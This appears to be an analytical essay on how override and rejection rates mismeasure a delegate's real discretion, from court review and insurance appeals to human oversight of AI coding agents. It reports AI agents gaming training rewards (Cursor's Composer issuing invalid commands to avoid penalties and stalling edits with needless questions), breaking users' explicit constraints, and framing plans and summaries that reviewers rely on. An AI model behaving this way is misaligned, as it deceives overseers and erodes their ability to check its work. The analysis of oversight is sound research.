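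The new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher accept rate. Suppose the old version had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30. The new one would show 79, and users would accept about 38 percent of them, or 30 again. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The pattern doesn't depend on the starting figure of 30, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the rejection rate fell because Tab had stopped showing many of those they would have refused. Programmers presumably welcomed this, but it isn't evidence that they gave Tab more latitude.

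How boldly an agent acts depends on what it is rewarded for. In Stiglitz's model, an agency that cared only about surviving review would choose x = 0 and never lose. GitHub had a mild form of this problem with its coding assistant, Copilot, which it originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance can wrongly favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many characters users accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, producing overlong completions with too many comments.

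Copilot is also a simple example of adaptation within a session. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept a suggestion. If so, one rejection could make the next suggestion less likely to appear.

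An AI agent can adapt to a refusal within a session, because the refusal usually stays in the conversation that the model reads before its next step. If a user refuses a command that deletes files, and the agent then avoids deletions for the rest of the session, the log will contain only one override, even though that refusal may have determined ten later choices.

Cursor has since trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses too. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two problems with this. First, Cursor initially threw out training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures didn't count against it. Second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits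 by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were probably useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many, and it made edits less often. Cursor's engineers noticed this and changed the reward.

Composer was handing decisions back to its users, so its realized discretion would have fallen along with its override rate. People usually expect discretion to rise as overrides fall, so an observer who counted only rejected edits might have thought that Composer was earning its users' trust.

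These systems differ from a strategic agency in several ways. Stiglitz's agency prefers bold decisions but gives up some boldness to survive review, whereas Tab's developer wrote its reward and based it mostly on acceptance. This kind of training can lower the override rate by making a system better at producing what people want, which is real agreement, or by making it better at avoiding rejection, as happened with Composer.

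An agency can also study the particular courts that will hear its cases, while Cursor pools responses from a large number of users. Training on these pooled responses teaches a system what typical users accept, so a programmer with unusual standards may keep rejecting much of its work. If a developer does not train on users' responses at all, its system will not learn from rejections between sessions, however many there are. Users can rarely tell whether a developer trains on their responses. A new version of the model can therefore suddenly change their override rate, even if they give it the same permissions and review it just as carefully.

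### Disputes that settle

Even if delegates never anticipated their reviewers, reversal rates would depend on which decisions people challenge. The classic account comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who asked in 1984 which legal disputes go to trial and which settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, sets out Priest and Klein's reasoning step by step.

Imagine placing every accident on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins any case beyond it. Both sides know the standard but can only estimate where their own case lies, and each turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

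plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages

Suppose a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more in total than settling, and the damages are $100,000. They will go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly on the standard puts that chance at 50 percent. A defendant who places the case one standard deviation lower (roughly the size of a typical error) puts it at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant places it three below, they disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

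Trials come mainly from close cases. As both sides get better at predicting outcomes, the few cases that still reach trial fall closer to the legal standard, in about equal numbers on either side. If both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will win about half. A change in the law would not alter this, because the parties would settle according to the new standard and the remaining trials would fall close to that instead. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could infer anything about the law from plaintiffs' win rate. If that were true of agencies, their reversal rates would be useless as a measure of discretion.

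Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection mutes changes in the win rate but doesn't erase them. The strong conclusion holds only as the parties' predictions become perfect, and if they were perfect there would be no trials to study. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to this limit because only about 1 percent of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99 percent settled. But judges decide many cases without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. In other countries it is often 20 percent or lower.

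Siegelman and Donohue ran what may be the only direct test of the strong conclusion, that selection keeps win rates the same even when the quality of suits changes. They reasoned that workers who can't find new jobs in a recession will bring weaker discrimination suits than they would in good times. If the strong conclusion were right, plaintiffs would still have won as often as before, but they won less often.

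There is also good evidence that selection occurs and that it doesn't always push win rates toward 50 percent. Studdert and Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including the ones that settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't. Doctors and their insurers may often know which cases they would lose, and settle them. If so, their record in court makes the doctors' care look better than it was.

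### Which government decisions reach a court

Stiglitz argues that selection matters much less in suits against the government than in private disputes, which are almost uncountable. Agencies issue few major rules. A major rule can cost an industry more than $100 million a year, so a lawsuit may be worth paying for even when it will probably fail, and an agency is unlikely to withdraw a finished rule to avoid one. An internal review at the EPA found that 80 percent of its rules over ten years had led to litigation.

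That figure is less reliable than it seems. Coglianese and Walters searched for EPA rules and the lawsuits against them, and their results suggest a lower rate. Stiglitz responds that many rules contain no real policy decision. In 2011, for example, the EPA published more than 500 final rules, but the government classed only 40 as significant.

Evidence from China suggests that selection can be strong even where suing the government is cheap. In *The Selection of Litigation against Government Agencies*, Cui and Wang examined national court statistics from 1989 to 2013. Filing a case cost slightly more than $7, and the special tribunals that heard these cases were so underused that delays were unlikely. Yet the share of filed cases that reached a decision was related to how often plaintiffs won, which would not be so if the decided cases were a random sample of those filed. Cui and Wang suspect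 hidden deterrents, such as the fear that an agency will retaliate. Another possibility is that courts pressed plaintiffs to withdraw in the same years that the courts became friendlier to agencies. Most of the suits were against county offices or smaller bodies, so they are weaker evidence about American industries that sue over major rules.

Selective challenge can make an agency's reversal rate rise while courts reverse fewer of its decisions. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions, people challenge 60 of them, and courts reverse 24, for a reversal rate of 40 percent. Courts then become more deferential, and people stop challenging 20 cautious decisions that courts would have upheld anyway. Courts reverse 20 of the 40 decisions that people still challenge, so the reversal rate rises to 50 percent even though the agency loses four fewer cases.

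This weakens one of Stiglitz's arguments, since the negative estimates he treats as evidence against anticipation could come from selection instead. But he has some evidence that selection changed little when *Chevron* was decided. A search of appeals-court cases on agencies and statutes returned 1,710 for 1983 and 1,942 for 1985, so people had not obviously stopped suing.

### Bounds on what nobody challenged

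When nobody knows what reviewers would have done with the unchallenged decisions, it is still possible to calculate the best and worst cases. Stiglitz does this by supposing first that the agency would have won all of the missing cases, and then that it would have lost them all. If people challenge a share c of decisions, and reviewers reverse a share r of those, the reversal rate for all decisions must lie between

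c × r and c × r + (1 − c)

Stiglitz suggests, as a reasonable guess, that about 80 percent of notable interpretations are challenged. Agencies lost 42 percent of their cases in the appeals courts over the past century, so the share of all notable interpretations that courts would reject is between 34 and 54 percent, depending on how the unchallenged ones would have fared. The range is always as wide as the share of decisions that nobody challenged.

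Comparisons over time depend on whether the share of missing cases changes. When Stiglitz applies the method to the courts' turn toward deference after 1937, the missing cases make little difference if their share stays the same, even at 75 percent. But if the share rises from 25 to 40 percent, the effect of the turn on agencies' win rate could be anything from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 14. Even this assumes that the missing cases would all have gone the same way in both periods.

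The bounds for an AI agent can be much wider. Suppose a developer reads 20 of an agent's 200 changes and undoes 3. The reversal rate is 15 percent of the changes read, but if the developer had read all 200, it could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 91.5 percent. That range assumes the developer judged the 20 correctly, although a hurried reader may have let bad changes through.

American health insurance provides a real case with a range almost as wide. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people in Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people. The insurers require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many services, and patients or their doctors can appeal a denial to the insurer. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, has the most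 recent national figures that include the number of appeals. In 2024, insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part, or 4.1 million. People appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, about 470,000, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, about 380,000.

The insurers overturned about four in five of the denials that were appealed, but only 9.3 percent of all denials, because 88.5 percent went unappealed. Nobody knows how they would have ruled on the rest. If those had been appealed too, the overall reversal rate could have been anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent, so the rate among appealed denials doesn't show that four in five of all denials were mistakes.

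The range narrows if we assume that people tend to appeal the denials they are most likely to overturn. The rest would then succeed no more often, and the upper bound falls to 80.7 percent. This assumption seems plausible, though the decision to appeal must also depend on how ill the patient is and how much paperwork the doctor is willing to do. Some evidence suggests that people don't choose very carefully. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and the success rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. If the earlier appeals had been only the strongest cases, the additional ones should have lowered the success rate. This evidence is weak, because the mix of denials may also have changed.

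A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Insurers may also be anticipating outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent body. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) cites a federal inspector general's suggestion that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of the standard denials that people appealed. The largest insurers overturned 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review.

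Nobody can calculate bounds from these 2025 figures because the federal rule that made insurers publish them requires percentages but not the number of appeals. The 67 percent could be based on appeals of a tenth of the denials or a hundredth.

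## A model that separates informed approval from rubber-stamping

Even when every choice goes to someone who could overrule it, that person may approve some without looking. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of this problem. The paper is about companies, but the model fits any principal who can overrule a delegate.

### Formal and real authority

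Having the right to make a decision (formal authority) doesn't guarantee effective control over it (real authority). Shareholders, for example, have the right to elect a company's directors but often have little control over them. The directors may defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in what each party knows. In their model, a principal and a delegate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one is so bad that neither party would choose blindly. The delegate investigates and, if it learns what the projects are worth, proposes the one it likes best. The principal also investigates, and she learns what every project is worth with probability E, which she can raise by putting in more effort. In the simplest version, only two projects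 are worth considering, and both parties prefer the same one with probability a, called the delegate's congruence.

If the principal is informed, she picks her own favorite, whatever the delegate proposed. If she is uninformed, she approves the proposal, because it is a better bet than a random project or none at all. She therefore overrules the delegate only when she is informed and disagrees:

override rate = E × (1 − a)

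She approves the remaining proposals but has examined only a share E of them, leaving 1 − E unexamined. The share of proposals she would have rejected but let through is (1 − E) × (1 − a). Very different situations can produce the same override rate.

| Situation | E | a | Override rate | Unexamined | Unwanted but let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She examines everything and nearly always agrees | 1 | 0.97 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
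| She examines some proposals and usually agrees | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3% | 70% | 7% |
| She examines almost nothing and never agrees | 0.03 | 0 | 3% | 97% | 97% |

The last row is a limiting case. Aghion and Tirole require a > 0, because a principal who knew that every proposal was wrong would have no reason to approve any. But a value just above zero gives almost the same figures.

Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts and 39 percent of plans. If they behaved like this principal, we could infer only that they examine at least 3 percent of the prompts and at least 39 percent of the plans. A high override rate is therefore stronger evidence that users are paying attention than a low rate is that they aren't.

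Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret, because the principal adjusts her effort to the delegate. In the model, she investigates more when she has more at stake and less when the delegate is more congruent. Suppose the delegate always has a proposal, her favorite project is worth B, and investigating costs her ½cE², where c sets how expensive her attention is. She then does best by choosing

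E = (1 − a) × B ÷ c

If B ÷ c is 3 and a is 0.9, she examines 30 percent of proposals and overrules 3 percent, as in the middle row of the table. If the delegate improves until a is 0.95, she examines 15 percent and overrules 0.75 percent. Overrides fall by three quarters, although the delegate's unwanted proposals have only halved. Unwanted proposals that get through fall from 7 percent of all proposals to about 4 percent. Anyone who judged the delegate by its override rate would think it had improved much more than it had.

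### Who decided when an informed principal agrees?

When a developer reads an AI agent's plan for a password-reset page, knows the alternatives and approves the plan, the decision could be credited to the agent or to the developer. How to count realized discretion depends on which one gets the credit. Counting every choice that the principal did not overrule gives 97 percent in all three rows of the table, while counting only the choices she did not examine gives 0, 70 and 97 percent respectively.

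Aghion and Tirole's wording mostly supports counting unexamined choices. They write that "formal authority prevails when the principal is informed", whether or not she picks the project the delegate proposed. So an informed principal who agrees has still made the decision. A later passage is less clear. There they give the principal real authority when she is informed and disagrees, and write that "otherwise" she rubber-stamps the proposal and the delegate has real authority. Taken literally, "otherwise" includes the cases where she is informed and agrees. But she has no need to rubber-stamp a project she already knows is her favorite, so they presumably mean the cases where she is uninformed.

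If the delegate had proposed a different project, an informed principal would still have ended up with the same one, but an uninformed principal would have approved the new proposal. The delegate's choice therefore affected the outcome only when the principal was uninformed. Also, if realized discretion were defined as the share of choices not overruled, it would equal one minus the override rate, and the override rate would measure it perfectly however little anyone reviewed the choices.

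Realized discretion is therefore better defined as 1 − E, the share of choices that the principal did not examine. This share should include only choices where the rules left the delegate more than one option, which excludes cases like the 11 percent rise in Social Security payments.

This definition probably understates how much real delegates decide. The model's informed principal knows what every project is worth, but a developer who reads a proposed change may understand only that change. If it is good enough, the developer may approve it without thinking of two other designs that would have been just as good. The agent has then chosen among three acceptable designs, even though the developer read its work carefully. For a delegate like the one in the middle row, the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

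Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, where subordinates hold back because they anticipate being overruled. Their model implies that it also needs correcting for how often superiors checked.

### How principals lose control

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that give a delegate more real authority while the principal keeps the right to decide. One is that the principal has many subordinates and is overloaded. If the burden of examining proposals depends on the total attention she gives to all delegates, a principal who examined 30 percent of one delegate's proposals will examine 10 percent from each of three identical delegates. Her override rate falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, and the unexamined share rises from 70 to 90 percent,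 although the delegates are no better.

Developers can add AI agents much faster than they can hire people. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for supervising several coding agents at once with 16 participants. They completed more tasks, ran more agents at a time and spent less effort keeping track of them, but some felt less familiar with the code. Even a single agent can produce more than its user can read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

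Aghion and Tirole think some overload is good for a firm. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, and a boss who is too busy to interfere gives him more. This argument seems much weaker for AI agents. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to workplaces where a human and an AI system both look for good projects, and noted that AI systems have no significant effort costs. A developer therefore doesn't usually need to avoid overruling an agent to keep it motivated, though an agent trained on users' responses can become overly cautious, as Cursor's Composer did. In Athey and colleagues' model, the human may instead "fall asleep at the wheel", because the AI so often supplies the answer.

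Urgency has a similar effect to overload. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can launch a product immediately on the delegate's word, or investigate first and lose part of its selling life. The shorter that life, the sooner she stops investigating, and if congruence is high enough she doesn't investigate at all. A coding agent often can't continue while it waits for permission, so time spent reading the request delays the task. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. A principal who sees the work late is also more likely to approve it unread. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who first see the annual report when it is finished and usually have to accept it. A developer who first sees an agent's work on release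 day is in a similar position.

A principal may also want a reputation for not intervening. She lets her subordinates have their way on small matters, to keep them motivated, and overrules them only on important ones. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that all delegation within a firm is informal in this way, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, because the principal knows she disagrees and chooses not to act. Such restraint lowers the override rate below E × (1 − a). A principal who examines everything, dislikes 10 percent of it and overrules 3 percent would have the same override rate as the three in the table.

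Developers have little reason to protect an AI agent's morale, but they may let small faults go because correcting them is tedious. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. Some felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else. If a developer notices a fault but leaves it to avoid another review, the agent's choice stands even though someone examined it, so 1 − E can understate the agent's discretion in this case too.

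### When approving unread makes sense

In the model, an uninformed principal acts sensibly when she approves a proposal, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the delegate's favorite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. They note that if one of the delegate's options could harm her, she could withhold approval until the delegate gave her evidence that ruled out that option. A developer does something similar by refusing to merge a change until it has passed the tests.

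She must also decide whether becoming informed is worth the effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI system's drafts and wants to minimize the total time spent, including time lost later to errors that get through. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if the worker misses it. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent. If a missed error took only 60 minutes to deal with, the threshold would be 10 percent. A developer could then reasonably approve a throwaway prototype without reading it, even if the agent gets nearly one task in ten wrong.

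The error rate is hard to know. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If the true error rate is above 8.5 percent but the worker believes it is a tenth of that, the worker saves about 12 minutes on each task by trusting the drafts but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors.

Developers' habits fit this reasoning only partly. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review. Twenty-one percent often did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, compared with 36 percent for requests to use the internet or other connected services, which looks like a sensible response to the stakes. But developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven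 types. And among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some may have expected to catch any problems in the code later, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the same person's E can be high for code and low for commands.

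Approving an AI's work without reading it can also be sensible for the worker and bad for the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In the main example, the AI gets 65 percent of tasks right and the worker gets 75 percent. With the paper's numbers, a worker of middling efficiency who can barely spot the AI's errors raises their own payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 by delegating everything and checking nothing, because this saves so much effort. The employer's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker is neither biased nor mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also find that workers' behavior can change abruptly, so a small improvement in an AI system might lead someone to stop checking it altogether.

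### What the model leaves out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal learns either everything or nothing, whereas real reviewers often learn a little. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a defect, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic tests. In 35, their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. So E was 92 percent if any extra check counts as examination, but 49 percent if only checks that produced such evidence count. The lower figure is closer to the model's definition of "informed", although a reviewer can still misread the evidence.

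The formula also assumes that the principal is equally likely to examine good and bad proposals. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposals are bad. A developer who reads 30 at random will find about 3 of them, but one who picks the 30 that look riskiest might find 8. The override rate would then be about 3 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second, even though 70 percent of the proposals go unexamined in both.

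The model also omits approval fatigue. The principal chooses her effort regardless of how many proposals she has already seen that day. In practice, E may be much lower for the hundredth prompt of the day than for the first, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such a decline can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. The model also assumes that the principal always knows whether she is informed, but a real reviewer may not. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who failed to fix a hidden defect still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

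The model's most serious omission may be that a delegate can shape what the principal sees. Aghion and Tirole consider a mild form of this, in which a delegate that fears being overruled withholds information that would make the principal's investigation easier. But their delegate can't make her believe she is informed when she isn't. An AI agent often writes the plan, the tests and the summary that its user relies on to judge its work. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer would skim the agent's reasoning and conclude that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Even an honest summary can mislead the user by leaving out an important detail. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that selects the options and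 frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision.

Some developers now have AI agents do the reviewing too. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes one who has models from several companies audit each other's work. This may catch faults that a tired human would miss, but the developer is no better informed without reading what the reviewers found. A developer who sees only the reviewers' verdict has moved some of the discretion from one AI agent to others.

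## Rejections and interruptions while an AI agent is working

A coding agent's session log can record several kinds of override, including plans the user sent back, commands the user refused and turns the user cut short. It can also record the agent's own questions and actions that other software blocked. Anthropic published figures for most of these events in Claude Code in February and August 2026, and a few other groups have comparable data. The rates range from well under 1 percent to nearly half, largely because each has a different denominator.

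### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans seems to support the reflex explanation, since users are evidently willing to say no when they read something, but the gap could have other causes.

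A plan contains many choices, while a prompt usually contains one. Suppose a plan makes 16 separate choices, and the user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39 percent

A user who read plans and prompts with equal care could reject them at exactly the rates Anthropic found. Real plans vary in length, and objections to different parts of a plan are probably related, but the gap between the two rates is still weak evidence of inattention.

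Users may also care more about the decisions in a plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to either the user or Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A user who is happy to leave commands to the agent has little reason to refuse one, so the low refusal rate would reflect discretion that the user meant to give.

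Plans are also easier to judge than raw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what products show people when asking for approval. Plans and previews of file edits give the most information, but most prompts show only a single line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run the Python file setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

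Rejecting a plan takes very little effort. In Claude Code, the user selects "No, keep planning" and can then tell Claude what to change. A user who likes the plan but wants to add a feature may well choose this option, and the log will record a rejection. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one, so they may be pickier than average.

A better test of attention would show the same risky command to some users inside a plan and to others in a prompt. If users objected to it far more often in the plan, the difference could not come from the number of choices or from which users like to plan.

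The refusal rate for prompts has also fallen, apparently by more than half in five months. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. Neither article explains the change. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become more used to clicking "approve". Standing rules that let commands run without a prompt are a less likely cause. People presumably write most of these rules for commands they would have approved anyway, and removing those commands from the prompts should raise the refusal rate for the rest.

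### Interruptions and experience

In Anthropic's February data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude run without manually approving any of its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 did it in over 40 percent.

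Experienced users auto-approve more often and also interrupt more often. These findings are compatible because the auto-approval figure is a share of sessions and describes how people set up the work, while the interruption figure is a share of turns and describes what they did once the work was under way. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check actions before they run, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

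Suppose a beginner objects in one turn out of ten, always by refusing a permission prompt. Some months later, the same person has turned the prompts off and still objects in one turn out of ten, but now has to interrupt the agent to do so. The interruption rate has risen from zero to 10 percent and there is no longer a refusal rate to report, even though the person overrules the agent as often as before.

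Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. In its study of expertise, a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If users had a 1 percent chance of interrupting after each action, they would interrupt about 5 percent of the five-action turns and 11 percent of the 12-action turns, without watching any more closely. This is only an illustration, because expertise in that study meant knowledge of the task, not time spent using Claude Code. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

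The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have interrupted more from the start. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so they don't establish that the same people auto-approve and interrupt.

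*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and this rate was stable over time. It also stayed between 3.5 and 5.2 percent whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code that users kept in a session or none of it. An agent's share of the code is not the same as its share of the decisions, but this result suggests that interruption rates alone are a poor measure of discretion.

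### What an interruption means

Only some interruptions reflect disagreement. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 of them by reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
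| To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic doesn't list the reasons for the remaining 32 percent of interruptions. Experienced users interrupt 9 turns in 100. If they do so for the same reasons as everyone else, about 3 of those interruptions involve context or corrections, about 3 involve the other listed reasons, and about 3 are unexplained.

Even these categories mix different kinds of intervention. The largest could include both telling Claude which database the shop uses, which supplies a fact it lacked, and telling it to undo a change to that database, which overrules it. The category "slow, hanging or excessive" covers both an agent that has frozen and one that has done more than the user wanted.

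A simple count of interventions also gives a small correction the same weight as a complete takeover. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who share tasks with agents that operate websites, records the ratio of human steps to agent steps, how far into the task the person intervenes, and whether the agent gets control back. Suppose one user corrects the date on a booking form and lets the agent carry on, while another takes over halfway through and does the remaining 30 steps. Each has intervened once, but the agent decided much less of the second task.

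Most visible objections come after the agent has finished its turn. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on 45.7 percent of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This is about ten times the interruption rate. Users interrupted or pushed back about half the time, so counting only interruptions would miss most of their objections. Some of the pushback may not be disagreement, since a user who reports that a page still crashes is describing a result that the agent was also trying to avoid.

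In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons for such objections. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, for example by turning a small database change into a much larger one. In 27 percent, it had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request omitted something important.

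An agent that breaks a constraint takes latitude the developer had refused it, whereas one that fills a gap in a vague request has been given latitude but used it in a way the developer dislikes. An override rate that combines both kinds of objection can't show whether an agent exceeds its authority or uses it badly.

Chat logs also miss objections that developers never type, so a dissatisfied developer may appear satisfied. Tang and colleagues left out cases in which a developer silently discarded the agent's work or edited the code directly, because the conversation gives no sign of them.

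### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also return a decision to the user before anyone overrides it, as Cursor's Composer did when it delayed risky edits by asking questions.

Not every question has this effect. Anthropic found that 35 percent of Claude's stops offered a choice of approaches, 13 percent were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting. In all of these, about three fifths of the stops, the user gets to decide something. In another 21 percent, Claude stopped to get diagnostic information or test results, and in 12 percent it needed a password or some other kind of access. Those stops were mostly due to missing information or permissions, and didn't give the user a choice.

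Researchers disagree about how often agents ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked. They counted questions in only about 3 percent of its turns, and were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's figure. The two groups studied different users in different months, and may have counted different things as questions.

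Product settings, such as auto mode's nudge to keep working without asking, also affect how many overrides occur per session. Suppose a task involves 20 unclear choices and users overrule one in five of the agent's guesses. If the agent asks about 10 choices and guesses the other 10, users will overrule it about twice. If the nudge makes it ask about only 2 and guess 18, they will overrule it three or four times. Overrides per session nearly double because the agent is settling many more choices itself, while the rate per guess stays the same.

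### Actions that no user sees

A refusal rate covers only the actions that produced a prompt. To turn it into a rate for everything the agent did, it must be multiplied by coverage:

refusals ÷ all actions = coverage × refusals ÷ prompts

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 400 of which prompt the user for approval, and the user refuses 12. The user has refused 3 percent of prompts but only 1.2 percent of actions. If the user then adds rules so that only 100 of 1,000 actions produce prompts, and still refuses 3 percent of those, the rate per action falls to 0.3 percent. The rate per prompt alone would show no change, although the user now decides on a quarter as many actions.

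Since the user never saw 600 of the original 1,000 actions, the share the user would have refused could be anywhere from 1.2 to 61.2 percent. The top of that range is very unlikely, because products usually skip prompts for harmless actions such as reading a file. But users can also skip prompts for actions that aren't harmless.

Of the active command-line users who had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, 5 percent allowed any shell command outright, according to Anthropic. Another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad in practice, such as one allowing any command that starts with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, such a rule lets the agent do almost anything. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 62 percent of users had at some point either run Claude Code in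 the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its safeguards turned off.

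Some of these rules are surely grants of discretion, but people also use them to get rid of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before an experiment. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Products that use past approvals to decide what to allow in future may therefore turn a tired user's clicks into a permanent permission.

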